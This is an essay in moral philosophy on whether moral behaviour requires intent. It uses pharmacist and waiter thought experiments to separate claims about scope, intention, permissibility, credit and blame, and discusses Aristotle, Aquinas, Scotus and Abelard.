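# Whether Moral Behaviour Requires Intent

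## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a person can behave morally or immorally without intending to, and about how far the morality of an act depends on what the person had in mind. Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics*, tied praise and blame to what people do voluntarily, and thought that lawmakers also needed to understand the voluntary because they hand out honours and punishments. In the nineteenth century, the utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that the morality of an action "depends entirely upon the intention". According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, moral evaluation is mainly about intentional actions, but people sometimes deserve blame for unintentional ones, as when a drunk driver accidentally injures or kills someone.

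The question of whether moral behaviour requires intent can mean several things. Someone who asks it may want to know which acts can be morally judged at all, whether intention is what makes an act good or bad, whether a bad intention can make an allowed act forbidden, or what a person must have meant to do to deserve credit or blame. A person can consistently think intent is required in some of these senses and not in others, so two people who seem to disagree may be answering different questions.

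### Five pharmacists and a waiter

A pharmacist hands a patient the wrong medicine, and the patient dies. There are at least five ways this could have come about.

- (a) The pharmacist wants the patient dead and chooses the medicine for that purpose.
- (b) The right medicine is in the storeroom. To save time, the pharmacist hands over what is on the counter, knowing that it will probably kill the patient.
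- (c) The pharmacist takes down a bottle without checking the label, and it is the wrong bottle.
- (d) The pharmacist checks the label carefully, but somebody has falsified it so well that nobody could have noticed.
- (e) The pharmacist is sleepwalking.

The patient dies in all five cases. The cases differ in the pharmacist's part in the death, and each difference matters to some theories of morality but not to others.

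An example with a good outcome also helps, because views that look sensible about blame can look odd about praise. A waiter who wants to get home early clears away a diner's glass before she has drunk from it. Neither of them knows that the glass contains poison, so the waiter saves her life by accident.

### What "moral" and "amoral" can mean

The word "moral" has two meanings, each with its own opposite. Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, observed that people often use it to mean morally right or good, and then its opposite is "immoral". In phrases such as "moral problem", "moral code" and "moral argument", it means "pertaining to morality", and its opposite is "nonmoral", or in much everyday English "amoral".

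The question whether a moral act needs intent can be read in two ways. It can ask whether what the sleepwalking pharmacist did is open to moral judgement at all, or is like a roof tile falling on somebody. It can also ask whether the waiter did something morally good. Someone might think that the waiter's act is open to moral judgement but is neither good nor bad. The introduction to *Dimensions of Moral Agency* assigns the two contrasts to different branches of the subject. The contrast between moral and immoral belongs to normative ethics, which asks which acts are right or good, and the contrast between moral and amoral belongs to metaethics, which asks what it means for an act to be moral. An argument that settles one question may therefore leave the other open.

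"Amoral" is harder still, because it has three senses that writers often slide between.

An act may be amoral because it lies outside moral assessment. A reflex is the usual example. *Ethical Terms*, a teaching page from Lander University, reserves the word "nonmoral" for this sense, but notes that dictionaries treat it as a synonym of "amoral", so that physics counts as an amoral discipline. *Amoral Actions and Relational Knowledge* (2024) uses "amoral" for actions outside the moral domain and argues that ordinary moral agents perform some of them.

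An act may also be amoral because somebody has assessed it and found nothing to praise or condemn, like taking a sip of water or putting the left shoe on first. Philosophers usually call such an act indifferent. Acts outside moral assessment also receive neither praise nor blame, but the assessment of an indifferent act could change if the facts were different. If the water contains hemlock and the drinker knows it, the sip is no longer neutral.

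Finally, "amoral" may describe the person who acts, if that person has no grasp of right and wrong or no interest in them. Lander University's examples are the sociopath and the very young child. Milo (1998), in *Virtue, Knowledge, and Wickedness*, distinguished people who never bother to consider whether an act is wrong from people who believe it is wrong but don't care. In an earlier book, Milo had used "amorality" only for the first kind of unconcern and called the second "moral indifference", so the terms vary even within one philosopher's work.

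This last sense differs from the other two. An act that is outside assessment, or neutral, cannot also be immoral. But if the murderous pharmacist knows that killing is wrong and does not care, the killing is both amoral in Milo's sense and immoral. The senses also differ in how they relate to intent. If only willed acts are open to assessment, the sleepwalker's act is outside it because it was not willed. But someone who tells a lie without a thought for the rules against lying still lies on purpose, and the Lander page accordingly notes that this use makes "amoral" intentional. So whether an amoral act requires intent depends on the sense of the word. Midgley, in *Is 'Moral' a Dirty Word?*, compared "moral" to a small carpet in a room that has been enlarged, which people pull this way and that to cover the bare spaces. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by saying which sense they mean.

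### Intention and its neighbours

An intention is what a person aims at in acting, either as the goal or as a means to it. Someone who mows the lawn early on a Sunday intends to have short grass, and also intends to push the mower, because that is how the grass gets short. If the gardener expects the noise to wake the neighbour but does not aim at that, waking the neighbour is a foreseen effect. A rough test is whether the plan would have failed without the result. The lawn is just as neat if the neighbour sleeps on, so this gardener does not intend to wake the neighbour. A gardener who mows out of spite does, because that plan fails if the neighbour sleeps on. By the same test, the murderous pharmacist intends the death, while the hurried pharmacist in (b) only foresees it, because the hurried pharmacist's plan goes just as well if the patient survives.

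The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word "intention": intention for the future (the pharmacist decides on Sunday to poison the patient on Monday), the intention with which someone acts (she hands over the bottle in order to kill), and intentional action (she hands it over intentionally rather than letting it slip). Philosophers of action have mostly tried to find what unites these. The intention with which someone acts matters most for moral questions, but describing an act as intentional does not always imply that the person had such an intention.

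In the broad sense, a person acts intentionally when they are aware of what they are doing, whether or not they aim at it, so they can do something intentionally without intending it. The standard example comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* shaped the modern subject. A man pumping water into the cistern of a house realises that the water is poisoned, but he goes on pumping because that is his job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, even though he neither intended nor desired their deaths. Anscombe used a narrower sense. She defined intentional action through the answers people can give to the question "Why?", and she did not count "I was only doing my job" among the answers that would make the poisoning intentional. She also asked whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying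 what they are, and the same question applies to the pharmacist in (b). In the broad sense, that pharmacist intentionally exposes the patient to a probable death without intending the death.

Whether an act is intentional also depends on how one describes it. The pharmacist in (c), who never looks at the label, intentionally hands over a bottle but does not intentionally hand over the wrong medicine. These are two descriptions of the same movement, and she is aware of only the first. The American philosopher Donald Davidson used this idea to distinguish actions from other events. According to an entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". On this view, the careless pharmacist and the deceived one both act. If the sleepwalker does nothing that is intentional under any description,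 then (e) contains no action, only an event involving a pharmacist. The waiter intentionally clears the glass but does not intentionally save the diner, so that case has the same structure as (c) and (d).

A motive is the desire, feeling or reason that moves someone to form an intention. The definition goes back to a footnote in Mill's *Utilitarianism*, where the intention is "what the agent wills to do" and the motive is the feeling that makes the agent will it. The murderous pharmacist might kill for an inheritance, from hatred, or from pity for a patient in pain, but her intention is the same in each case. A person can also have a motive without a matching intention. Suppose the pharmacist in (d) stands to inherit the patient's house and has sometimes caught herself wishing he would die soon. She still did not intend his death, because wishing for something does not commit her to bringing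 it about, and most philosophers of action treat that commitment as part of an intention.

That leaves "voluntary", which is wider than "intended" and which people often confuse with it. A voluntary act comes from the agent's own will, without force or relevant ignorance. This is close to Aristotle's account, in which the act originates in the agent, who knows the particular circumstances. For Aristotle, force means that the agent contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. Sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm act voluntarily, though no one would choose to do it in fair weather. Relevant ignorance is ignorance of facts such as what one is doing, to whom, or with what. One of Aristotle's examples is a person who gives someone a drink to save him and kills him instead, which is very close to the pharmacist's case in (d). Not knowing that killing is wrong is not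 relevant ignorance, and Aristotle thought people deserve blame for ignorance of that sort.

Aristotle allowed that children and animals act voluntarily, although they do not choose in the full sense, which involves deliberation, so an act can be voluntary without much thought. He also did not accept all factual ignorance as an excuse. He noted that lawmakers punish people whose ignorance comes from carelessness, on the assumption that they had it in their power to take care, and double the penalty for offenders who were drunk. The pharmacist in (c) does not voluntarily give the patient the wrong medicine, since she does not know that it is wrong, but she is responsible for not knowing.

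### Five claims about intent

With these terms in hand, the original question separates into five claims.

1. The scope claim: only acts that come from the agent's will are open to moral assessment.
2. The intention-only claim: the agent's intention alone makes an act morally good or bad.
3. The permissibility claim: an agent's intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong.
4. The credit claim: a right act earns praise only if the agent did it from the right motive.
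5. The blame claim: nobody is blameworthy for a wrong they did not intend or knowingly do.

The claims are about different things. An act is permissible if it is not morally wrong, and a person is blameworthy if they deserve blame. Someone might say that the pharmacist in (d) was wrong to hand over that bottle but is not blameworthy. The credit claim is about what philosophers call moral worth, which is the credit a person earns for a right act because of why they did it.

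The scope claim only restricts which acts are open to moral assessment. In chess, only players make moves, so a gust of wind that shifts a bishop has not made an illegal move. It doesn't follow that a player's intention decides whether a move is legal. Similarly, a person can hold that only willed acts are open to moral assessment and still reject the intention-only claim by assessing those acts entirely by their results. The scope claim doesn't imply the blame claim either. Aristotle confined praise and blame to what is voluntary but still approved of punishing the careless.

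The intention-only claim and the permissibility claim are different ideas, though they are easy to mistake for a stronger and a weaker version of one. A person can accept the permissibility claim and deny that intention is all that counts. The best-known example is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a side effect is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means would not be. On this view, a doctor who gives a dying patient a large dose of morphine in order to kill acts wrongly, while a doctor who gives the same dose to relieve pain, foreseeing an earlier death, may act permissibly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* recounts that Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian usually credited with the doctrine, also held that a well-intended act becomes unlawful if it is out of proportion to its end, so a good intention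 is not enough.

The gap is narrower in the other direction. Suppose that intention alone makes acts good or bad. Then a man who gives to a hospital purely to humiliate a rival donor has done something bad. It doesn't follow that he has done something wrong, meaning something he was not permitted to do, since one could say that he was free to give the money even though giving it was nasty. The permissibility claim follows only if every bad act is also wrong. Similarly, the intention-only claim implies that what the sleepwalker does is neither good nor bad, but it does not settle whether that is because the act falls outside moral assessment or because it is neutral.

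Someone can accept the permissibility claim and reject the blame claim. Defenders of double effect can still blame people for some harms they did not intend. A common misreading of the doctrine, according to the same encyclopedia entry, is that calling civilian deaths in war "unintended" shows that the people who dropped the bombs are not responsible for them.

Credit and blame can have different requirements, and someone can consistently set a higher bar for credit. A person may refuse the waiter any credit for saving the diner, since he was only thinking of getting home, and still blame the pharmacist in (c), who was not thinking of the patient at all. That means accepting the credit claim and rejecting the blame claim. Someone more forgiving could do the reverse, praising anyone who knowingly does the right thing, for whatever reason, and blaming only those who knowingly do wrong.

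The blame claim does not depend on the others either. Someone could judge every act by its consequences and think that all five pharmacists, including the sleepwalker, did the wrong thing, but blame only those in (a) and (b), because only they knew what they were likely to cause. This person would accept the blame claim but reject the scope, intention-only and permissibility claims. These judgements leave open what they think about the waiter.

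## Which acts are open to moral assessment at all

The scope claim limits moral assessment to acts that come from the agent's will. Its classic source is Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, though the strength of Aristotle's wording varies slightly between translations. In F. H. Peters's version, praise or blame goes "only to what is voluntary", while W. D. Ross's has no "only". Aristotle's later argument favours the stronger wording. He argues that lawmakers honour good conduct to encourage it and punish bad conduct to deter it, and that nobody tries to encourage people to do what is not in their power. Persuading someone not to be hot or hungry is no use, because they will feel it anyway.

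This argument has a gap because it rests only on what praise and punishment can achieve. A town that fined pharmacists for every wrong bottle, including bottles with undetectably false labels, might well end up with more careful pharmacists. Usefulness alone would then not limit punishment to voluntary acts. Limiting moral assessment to voluntary acts also requires the premise that it is unfair to hold against people what did not come from them.

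### Force, ignorance and regret

Aristotle excused people for force and for ignorance, but he defined both excuses narrowly. Suppose a man does something shameful because a tyrant who holds his parents and children will otherwise kill them. Aristotle called such acts mixed but closer to voluntary, since the man moves his own limbs and could refuse. People still praise someone who endures disgrace for a great end, blame someone who endures it for a trifle, and pardon someone who gives way under pressure that no human being could withstand. Aristotle also thought there were some acts that no threat could force on a person, and he found it absurd that anything could have "forced" Euripides' Alcmaeon to kill his mother.

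Aristotle argued that pleasure does not force people to act, because if it did, everything anyone does would be forced. He also thought it ridiculous for people to take credit for their noble acts while blaming pleasant things for their base ones. Acts done from anger or appetite are voluntary on his view too. Someone who slaps a colleague in a sudden rage acts voluntarily, even though he did not choose to do it in Aristotle's sense, which excludes acts on the spur of the moment. So for Aristotle, an act does not have to be planned to be open to moral assessment.

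Being voluntary is at most a necessary condition for an act to be open to moral judgement. Aristotle thought that animals act voluntarily, but hardly anyone thinks a dog does something immoral when it steals food.

Ignorance excuses a man who does not know that what he is repeating is a secret, or who lets off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it works. For Aristotle, nothing a person does because of such ignorance is voluntary, but it is involuntary only if the person regrets it afterwards. A person who feels no regret belongs in a class between the two, which Ross translated as "not voluntary" and writers usually call non-voluntary.

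If the pharmacist with the falsified label is horrified to learn that the patient died, she killed him involuntarily. If she is pleased because she will inherit his house, she killed him non-voluntarily. Her later feelings cannot change the origin of the act, so regret is probably best read as a sign that the act was involuntary, meaning against her will and not merely without it. If she welcomes the death, it did not go against her will, though she did not will it either. The waiter who saved the diner also acted non-voluntarily, since he did not know about the poison and presumably isn't sorry that she lived.

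Aristotle said that involuntary acts receive pardon and sometimes pity. Pardoning the horrified pharmacist is already a kind of moral assessment, because it means accepting that something went wrong in what she did and then not holding it against her. The man whom the wind carries off is different, since there is no conduct of his to pardon. Aristotle's text therefore supports only a limited version of the scope claim, that praise and blame of a person require a voluntary act.

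### Aquinas on leaves, walks and beards

Thomas Aquinas held that acts are "human" or "moral" insofar as they come from reason, in *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, question 18 in one part of his *Summa Theologiae*. Outward movements count only insofar as they are voluntary, because the will uses the parts of the body as its instruments. A man who scratches his beard or shifts his foot without deliberating is following his imagination. Aquinas called such an act indifferent, but only in the sense that it falls outside the class of moral acts.

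This boundary is narrower than Aristotle's. He counts a slap in a sudden rage as voluntary, but it does not obviously come from deliberation, and few people would want to class it with absent-mindedly stroking one's beard.

Aquinas held that a kind of moral act can be neutral but an individual moral act cannot. Whether a kind of act is good, bad or neutral depends on its object, meaning what the act has to do with. Giving alms to a poor man is a good kind of act, and taking someone else's property is a bad kind. Picking up a leaf or going for a walk is a neutral kind, because nothing in the description agrees or conflicts with reason. But anyone who goes for a walk does so at a particular time and for some purpose, and Aquinas argued that such particulars make each individual act good or bad.

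1. An individual act gets its goodness or badness from its end and circumstances as well as from its kind.
2. The role of reason is to direct acts to ends.
3. Any act that comes from deliberation either is directed to a fitting end or is not.
4. If it is, it agrees with reason and is to that extent good.
5. If it is not, reason has failed in its role, and the act is bad for that alone.
6. So every individual act that comes from deliberation is good or bad.

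A walk's purpose can make it good, as when someone goes to visit a sick friend, or bad, as when someone goes to avoid helping the friend move house. Aquinas held that one defect is enough to make an act bad, so even a walk with a good purpose can be bad if something else about it is wrong.

He considered the objection that if a kind of act is neutral, some acts of that kind should be neutral too. He replied that a neutral kind is one that does not settle whether its members are good or bad. Being human, for example, does not make anyone pale or dark, yet every actual person has some complexion.

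That reply works, and the third step cannot be false, because an act either has a fitting end or lacks one. The disputed step is the fifth, which treats the lack of a fitting end as a defect. By Aquinas's own account of badness, a lack is a defect only when the missing thing ought to be there. Lack of sight is a defect in a man, who ought to have it, but not in a stone. So the argument works only if every deliberate act ought to have a fitting end. Aquinas found some support for this in the Gospel of Matthew, which warns that people will have to account for their idle words on the day of judgement. He inferred that if every word is good or bad, every other act is too. But someone could accept the warning about idle talk without accepting that an aimless stroll is a fault.

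### The neutral party and the strict party

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan of the generation after Aquinas, denied that people must direct everything they do to a good end. Lex Christianorum (2011), a blog on natural law, quotes the relevant passage of his *Ordinatio*. Scotus distinguished three ways in which someone who loves God can refer an act to God. The reference is actual if they are thinking of God and loving God as they act. It is virtual if love of God led them to decide on the act but they are not thinking of God when they carry it out, as when someone resolves to do penance and later does it with their mind elsewhere. It is merely habitual if they still love God and the act could be referred to God, but their love played no part in bringing it about.

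Scotus then distinguished three ways an act can fail to be directed to God, a distinction that Aquinas's fifth step lacks. The act may be unsuited to being directed to him, as a minor sin is, or it may destroy the love of God, as a grave sin does, or nobody may have directed it there. Scotus saw nothing disorderly in the third case, because God does not oblige people to refer every act to him. Such an act also earns no merit, which he thought required at least a virtual reference. It is therefore indifferent. He thought the alternatives unreasonable, because a devout person who does many things without reflection would be either sinning or earning merit all day long.

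The argument can be made without belief in God, by asking whether people have a duty to give every deliberate act a worthwhile purpose. If they do not, an act without such a purpose can be harmless and still not good.

Bonaventure, an earlier Franciscan, reached a similar conclusion. According to Burroughs and Hennessey's *Indifferent Acts*, he held that some acts are neither meritorious nor sinful, because nobody is obliged to do them as acts of love for God, and that God neither rewards people for these acts nor counts them as sinners for doing them. According to the 1907 *Catholic Encyclopedia*, however, Bonaventure was speaking directly only of merit, meaning a claim to reward from God. Both sides agreed that an act can be morally good without earning such a reward, so his view is weaker evidence against Aquinas than it appears. The passage from Scotus is also about merit, although Lex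 Christianorum extends it to ordinary morality by putting right reason in God's place, and the 1907 article counts Scotus and his school as outright opponents of Aquinas on the moral question.

A stricter group of theologians accepted that a deliberate act needs a positively good end and concluded that any deliberate act without one is bad. According to the article on New Advent, people wrongly called them Thomists, after Aquinas, though they shared with him only the view that no deliberate act is neutral.

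### A bowl of soup

A librarian stops work for lunch. She considers soup and a sandwich and chooses soup, so the act is deliberate. She isn't eating to keep up her strength for the afternoon, to keep a colleague company or to honour God. If she thinks about morality at all, she only notices that there is nothing wrong with having soup. She eats a sensible amount and enjoys it.

For Aquinas's followers, this lunch is morally good. Eating as a kind of act is neutral, but according to the 1907 article an individual meal is good if its end is not evil and the person keeps within the limits that reason sets. The librarian meets both conditions. For Scotus's followers the lunch is neutral, because she does not refer it to any positively good end and it breaks no rule. If she had once resolved to look after her health out of love of God, and her regular lunch came from that resolution, she would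 be referring it to God virtually, and Scotus thought that such an act probably earns merit. For the strict party the lunch is a small wrong. Most of Aquinas's followers would accept that the lunch was neutral if the librarian were herself a Scotist, because they allowed that an act is neutral for someone who sincerely judges it to be neither good nor bad.

The strict verdict is hard to believe, and the 1907 article rejects it on the ground that even the most scrupulous people do not live by it. But Aquinas's own text is closer to it than his followers' summary suggests. He wrote that eating or resting in a well-ordered way serves virtue in a person who directs the body to the good of virtue. If the librarian has no such aim, and if enjoying soup is not by itself a fitting end, his fifth step makes her lunch bad. His followers avoid this by counting reasonable refreshment as a fitting end.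 Her lunch is then good, but only in the sense that nothing about it is unreasonable.

Aquinas may have been using "good" and "bad" in a broad sense. Aristotle had said that the spendthrift is not really a bad man, and Aquinas explained that Aristotle was calling people bad only if they were dangerous to others. Aquinas himself called anything opposed to right reason bad, including much that harms no one. A modern reader who finds it comical to call soup morally good is probably using "moral" in something like the narrower sense, which mostly concerns how people treat each other. In that sense Scotus is right about the librarian, whose lunch does not affect anyone else. If "moral" covers everything that reason can approve or criticise, Aquinas's answer is at least consistent. But in either sense, lacking a good purpose does not make an act bad unless there is a duty to have one, and neither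 Aquinas nor the strict party shows that there is.

None of these theologians doubted the scope claim. Both schools put absent-mindedly stroking one's beard outside morality. According to the 1907 article, they also agreed that deliberate reading or writing is morally neutral when done without any thought of right and wrong. That concession would make most of an ordinary working day neutral for everyone, which fits poorly with Aquinas's claim that every act that comes from deliberation is good or bad.

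### Habits, absent-minded acts and forgotten duties

The beard is an easy case because nothing hangs on it. Thoughtless conduct is not always so harmless.

- A senior doctor interrupts nurses whenever they speak, and has done it for so long that he no longer notices.
- A man leaving a restaurant, absorbed in a phone call, walks off with somebody else's coat.
- A father forgets to collect his daughter from nursery.

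None of the three deliberated about what they did. The father did not even make a movement that could be voluntary or involuntary, because his failure was an omission. If moral assessment reaches only what comes from deliberation, all three are as exempt from it as a man touching his beard. Yet people criticise the doctor's interruptions as rude and disrespectful, and they don't criticise the man for touching his beard.

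Defenders of the scope claim usually reply that such conduct traces back to earlier conduct that did come from the will. Aristotle already made this reply when he said that a man who is ignorant because he is drunk had the power not to get drunk. He considered the objection that a careless person may simply be the kind of person who does not take care. He answered that people become that kind of person by living slackly, just as they become unjust by cheating and self-indulgent by spending their time drinking. Character forms through repeated action, just as athletes train by repeating an activity. Someone who has thrown a stone can't call it back, but it was in his power to throw it. Someone who ruins his health by ignoring his doctors likewise cannot recover just by wishing to, but he is ill voluntarily, because he could once have avoided it.

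In general form, the reply is that conduct that does not come from the agent's will is still open to assessment if it results from earlier conduct that did, and if the agent knew, or could easily have known, where the earlier conduct was leading. The later conduct is then open to assessment because the earlier conduct was.

Drunkenness fits the tracing argument well, because the choice to drink is recent and easy to identify, and everyone knows what drink does. The double penalty for drunken offenders also suggests that lawmakers were judging the offence as well as the drinking, though Aristotle does not explain why the penalty is doubled. If only the decision to have a sixth glass of wine were open to criticism, the tracing argument could prove too little, because what a drunk man did afterwards would be just an unlucky result.

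Habits fit less well. The doctor may have picked up his habit of interrupting as a small boy by copying his father at the dinner table, at an age when, on Aristotle's account, he could act voluntarily but not choose. Aristotle thought that only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know that repeated acts form character, and people do know this as a general truth. But somebody can know it without ever noticing that he interrupts. The doctor's conduct is probably open to criticism because he could notice and stop but goes on year after year without doing so, and where he got the habit matters less.

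The father's case is harder still. Suppose that he has never been late before and sets an alarm every day, but today the alarm fails and he forgets. His forgetting can't be traced back to slack living. One could consistently say that it was sad but not open to moral assessment, but the nursery staff are likely to think that he has let his daughter down, and he is likely to agree. The other option is to stop looking for an earlier choice and rely on another of Aristotle's remarks, that careless people had it in their power to take care. Conduct is then open to assessment if it was in the agent's power, even if the agent neither chose it nor thought about it.

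The two versions of the scope claim differ on whether moral assessment requires intent. If "comes from the will" means "comes from deliberation", the claim does require something like intent, but it excludes the doctor and the father unless tracing brings them back in, and tracing doesn't always succeed. If it means "was in the agent's power", the claim includes both of them and still excludes the sleepwalker and the man in the wind, but it no longer requires intent, even at some earlier time. This version also needs an explanation of what it means for a person to be able to remember something when nothing reminds him of it, which is difficult to give. Whether the father deserves blame for forgetting is a further question.

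Tracing also works for good conduct, although people seldom use it that way. A nurse who trained herself to wash her hands between patients, for their sake, now does it while thinking about her holiday. This is very close to Scotus's virtual reference, with the patients in place of God. The washing is still connected to the concern that led to it, even though she isn't thinking of the patients. Her past can make the washing good if the doctor's past can make the interruptions bad.

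### What this means for the word "amoral"

Writers have used these labels in conflicting ways. Burroughs and Hennessey call a voluntary act that is neither good nor bad "amoral" and digestion "morally indifferent", which nearly reverses the usage that reserves "indifferent" for neutral acts. Aquinas used "indifferent" both for kinds of act such as picking up a leaf and for stroking one's beard, and had to explain each time which sense he meant.

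Whether a person can do something amoral on purpose depends on whether Aquinas or Scotus is right. If Aquinas is right, no deliberate act is neutral, so the only amoral acts are those outside moral assessment, which nobody deliberates about. Scotus holds that a deliberate act can be neutral, so on his view the librarian's lunch is amoral in that sense even though she intended to eat it.

"I wasn't thinking" does not show that an act was amoral on either view. It is a good answer from a man who was stroking his beard during a meeting. It may also be true of a doctor who has just talked over a nurse for the hundredth time, but she can reasonably reply that he has had years to start thinking about what he does.

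## The view that intention alone makes an act good or bad

Peter Abelard, a logician and theologian who taught in Paris a century before Aquinas, held the purest version of the view that intention alone makes an act good or bad. In his *Ethics*, also called *Know Yourself*, which he wrote in the late 1130s and never finished, he argued that no outward act is good or bad in itself. Aquinas later took the opposing view that some kinds of act are good and others bad. In 1140 a church council at Sens condemned Abelard for, among other things, teaching that deeds are morally indifferent.

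Abelard, in *On Sin*, an excerpt from the *Ethics*, compares an act to the sentence "Socrates is seated", which is true while Socrates sits and false once he stands up, although the sentence hasn't changed. Similarly, a man can do the same thing twice, and people will call it good the first time and bad the second because his intention has changed. Suppose a man visits his aunt every Sunday because he is fond of her, then finds out what is in her will and starts visiting for the money instead. The visits look the same, but on Abelard's view they have gone from good to bad.

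Examples like this show that intention can make a difference. To show that nothing else does, Abelard had to rule out the other candidates.

### The argument by elimination

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard*, Abelard divided wrongdoing into six components: vice, desire, pleasure, voluntariness, consent (together with intention), and the deed. He considered a component irrelevant to guilt if it can be present when someone behaves well or absent when someone behaves badly.

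Abelard defines vice as an inclination towards evil, which some people are born with. Someone with a violent temper who never gives way to it has the vice but does nothing wrong. The same goes for desire, since people can't simply stop wanting things but can decide whether to act on what they want.

William of Champeaux, Abelard's former teacher, thought all physical pleasure was bad because there had been none in Eden. Abelard replied with the case of a monk chained down in a soft bed between two women. The monk feels pleasure but does not consent, and Abelard thought nobody could call this a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard* (2004) describes his argument that if sexual pleasure is innocent within marriage, the pleasure cannot be what makes adultery wrong. If it is sinful, marriage could not make it innocent, and God would have allowed married couples to have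 sex only without pleasure, which nobody can do.

Abelard thought that people often sin without acting voluntarily. He borrowed from Augustine the case of a servant who kills a murderous master to save his own life. The servant wants to live, and Abelard thought that being willing to kill in order to live is different from wanting to kill. The servant endures the killing more than he wills it, but he consents to it, and Abelard counted that consent as a sin. Most people today would call the killing self-defence and see nothing wrong in it, so the example is no longer very persuasive. A better example is a man who sleeps with a married woman and wishes that she were single. He wants her but does not want to commit adultery, and he consents to it anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of an alcoholic who drinks while desperately wishing to be free of the desire to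 drink.

Abelard thought that a person could do a forbidden deed without being guilty. In one of his examples, a man sleeps with a woman whom he mistakes for his wife. Outwardly he does what an adulterer does, but he has not consented to adultery. In another, twins who grew up apart, unaware of each other's existence, meet, marry and sleep together, and Abelard found no fault in either of them. He also thought that a man who arranges to commit adultery and would go through with it is already guilty of it, even if the woman never turns up.

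Abelard used "consent" to mean being fully ready to act if the chance comes. A man who would have lost his nerve at the bedroom door has not consented. This makes consent hard to detect, sometimes even for the person himself, who may never find out what he would have done.

Abelard's "intention" is also broader than the aim of an act. It covers the person's whole understanding of what they are consenting to, including their reasons, the effects they expect, and whether they think it is right. So Abelard would not acquit the hurried pharmacist, who consents to an act that she expects will kill the patient and presumably believes is wrong.

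### What elimination leaves out

Part of the argument is about the meaning of "voluntary". Aristotle would have said that the servant acted voluntarily, as he said of the sailors who throw their cargo overboard in a storm. Abelard disagreed only because he used "voluntary" for what a person wants without reservation.

A more serious problem is that consent on its own fails Abelard's test. People often consent to harmless things, so consent can be present without guilt, just as pleasure can. Consent to something the person believes to be wrong does pass the test. The argument therefore depends on what people consent to, and Abelard's critics have concentrated on this point.

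The test also cannot show that a component makes no difference. A fever can make an illness worse, even though a person can be ill without one and can have a raised temperature after a hot bath without being ill. Similarly, Abelard's cases show that someone can be guilty without committing adultery and innocent despite committing it, but they don't show that a man who commits adultery is no worse than one who only tried to.

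Abelard also argued for this view with an example of two men who each have the money to found a shelter for the poor and fully intend to do it. Thieves rob one of them before he can start, and the other builds his shelter. Abelard thought that if the second man were morally better, rich people could make themselves better just by being rich, an idea he called "the height of insanity". This is a strong argument about the two men, though philosophers still disagree about how far luck in results can affect what people deserve. But it compares only the men, not their acts. Someone can agree that the robbed man is just as good as the other and still think that building the shelter was a good thing to do because people now have somewhere to sleep.

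### Sincere persecutors

If people are guilty only when they consent to what they believe is wrong, a persecutor with a clear conscience is not guilty. Abelard accepted this and applied it to the people who crucified Christ, an especially hard case for a Christian theologian. He concluded that they were not at fault, because they did not know who Christ was and believed that God required his execution. He even thought that they would have sinned by sparing him, because that would have gone against their consciences.

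Abelard judged the others who brought about the crucifixion differently. Judas was at fault because, out of some mixture of greed and fear, he betrayed a man he believed to be the Messiah. Christ deserves praise because he consented to die in order to please God, and he was right that it would. All of them helped bring about the same event, so Abelard thought the event could not make any of them good or bad.

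Abelard saw a difficulty in Christ's prayer that God forgive his killers because they don't know what they are doing. If nobody was at fault, there seems to be nothing to forgive. He answered by distinguishing between sinning in act and sinning in fault. The killers' act was against God's will, and God could punish them for it, but they showed no contempt for him, and contempt is what makes a sin a fault. Mews, in *On Sin*, considers the discussion as much a reading of the Gospel as a piece of ethics.

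Abelard held that an intention is good only if the belief behind it is true. He criticised those who call an intention good whenever the person believes they are acting well, and noted that the persecutors of the martyrs had believed this of themselves. In his view, someone who knowingly does wrong is bad, someone who does wrong in sincere error is blameless but not good, and a good person both means well and is right. Many people who object that Abelard excuses fanatics overlook that he excuses them without calling them good.

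According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abelard excused ignorance only if it was not negligent. This limit is sensible but fits badly with the idea that only consent matters. A pharmacist who does not check the label never consents to handing over the wrong medicine. Abelard could say that she consented to skipping the check, if she knew she ought to make it. But if she forgot to check, she consented to nothing she thought was wrong.

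### Whether the reply gives up the claim

Abelard's account of badness depends only on what is in the person's mind, but his account of goodness also requires the person's belief to be true. Whether this gives up the claim that intention alone makes an act good or bad depends on what the belief is about.

Suppose the belief behind an intention is a general moral one, such as that God wants people to kill heretics. Two people who share the belief are either both right or both wrong, so acts done with the same intention are always judged the same way. The claim that intention alone makes an act good or bad can therefore still hold, but it needs a standard of right and wrong that does not come from anyone's intention.

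Factual beliefs cause more trouble for this view. The pharmacist whose label somebody falsified means to help her patient and believes that the bottle will do it. A colleague across town has the same thoughts about a correctly labelled bottle. If a good intention requires true factual beliefs, the colleague is good and the first pharmacist is merely blameless, though they differ only in that a stranger tampered with one of the labels. Abelard refused to let a robbery change how he ranked the two founders of shelters, so he shouldn't let the tampering change how he ranks the two pharmacists.

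Abelard could avoid this by requiring only that the person's moral beliefs are true. Both pharmacists are then good, since it is true that one should help the sick. But the people who crucified Christ made a factual mistake about who he was. If their moral beliefs were also false, Abelard can still deny that they were good. If it really was right to execute a man who had done what they thought Christ had done, this requirement would make them good, which Abelard denied.

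According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abelard had a different standard. He thought that an intention is right if it conforms to the Golden Rule, to treat others as one would want to be treated, and that anyone can discover this rule by reason. This standard depends only on the intention, so it is consistent with the view that intention alone makes an act good or bad. Most persecutors do not meet it, because they would not want to be persecuted. But a fanatic does meet it if he sincerely says that he would want to be burned if he ever became a heretic.

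Abelard's interpreters disagree about whether intentions explain the goodness of deeds or the other way round. According to Peter King, in *Abelard's Intentionalist Ethics* (1995), Abelard reversed the common assumption of his day that a person should intend something only if bringing it about would be good. Abelard held instead that a person should bring something about only if intending it would be good. But Bejczy argued in *Deeds without value* (2003) that Abelard contradicts himself, because in his teaching the morality of the intended act determines whether the intention is good and whether consenting to the act is sinful.

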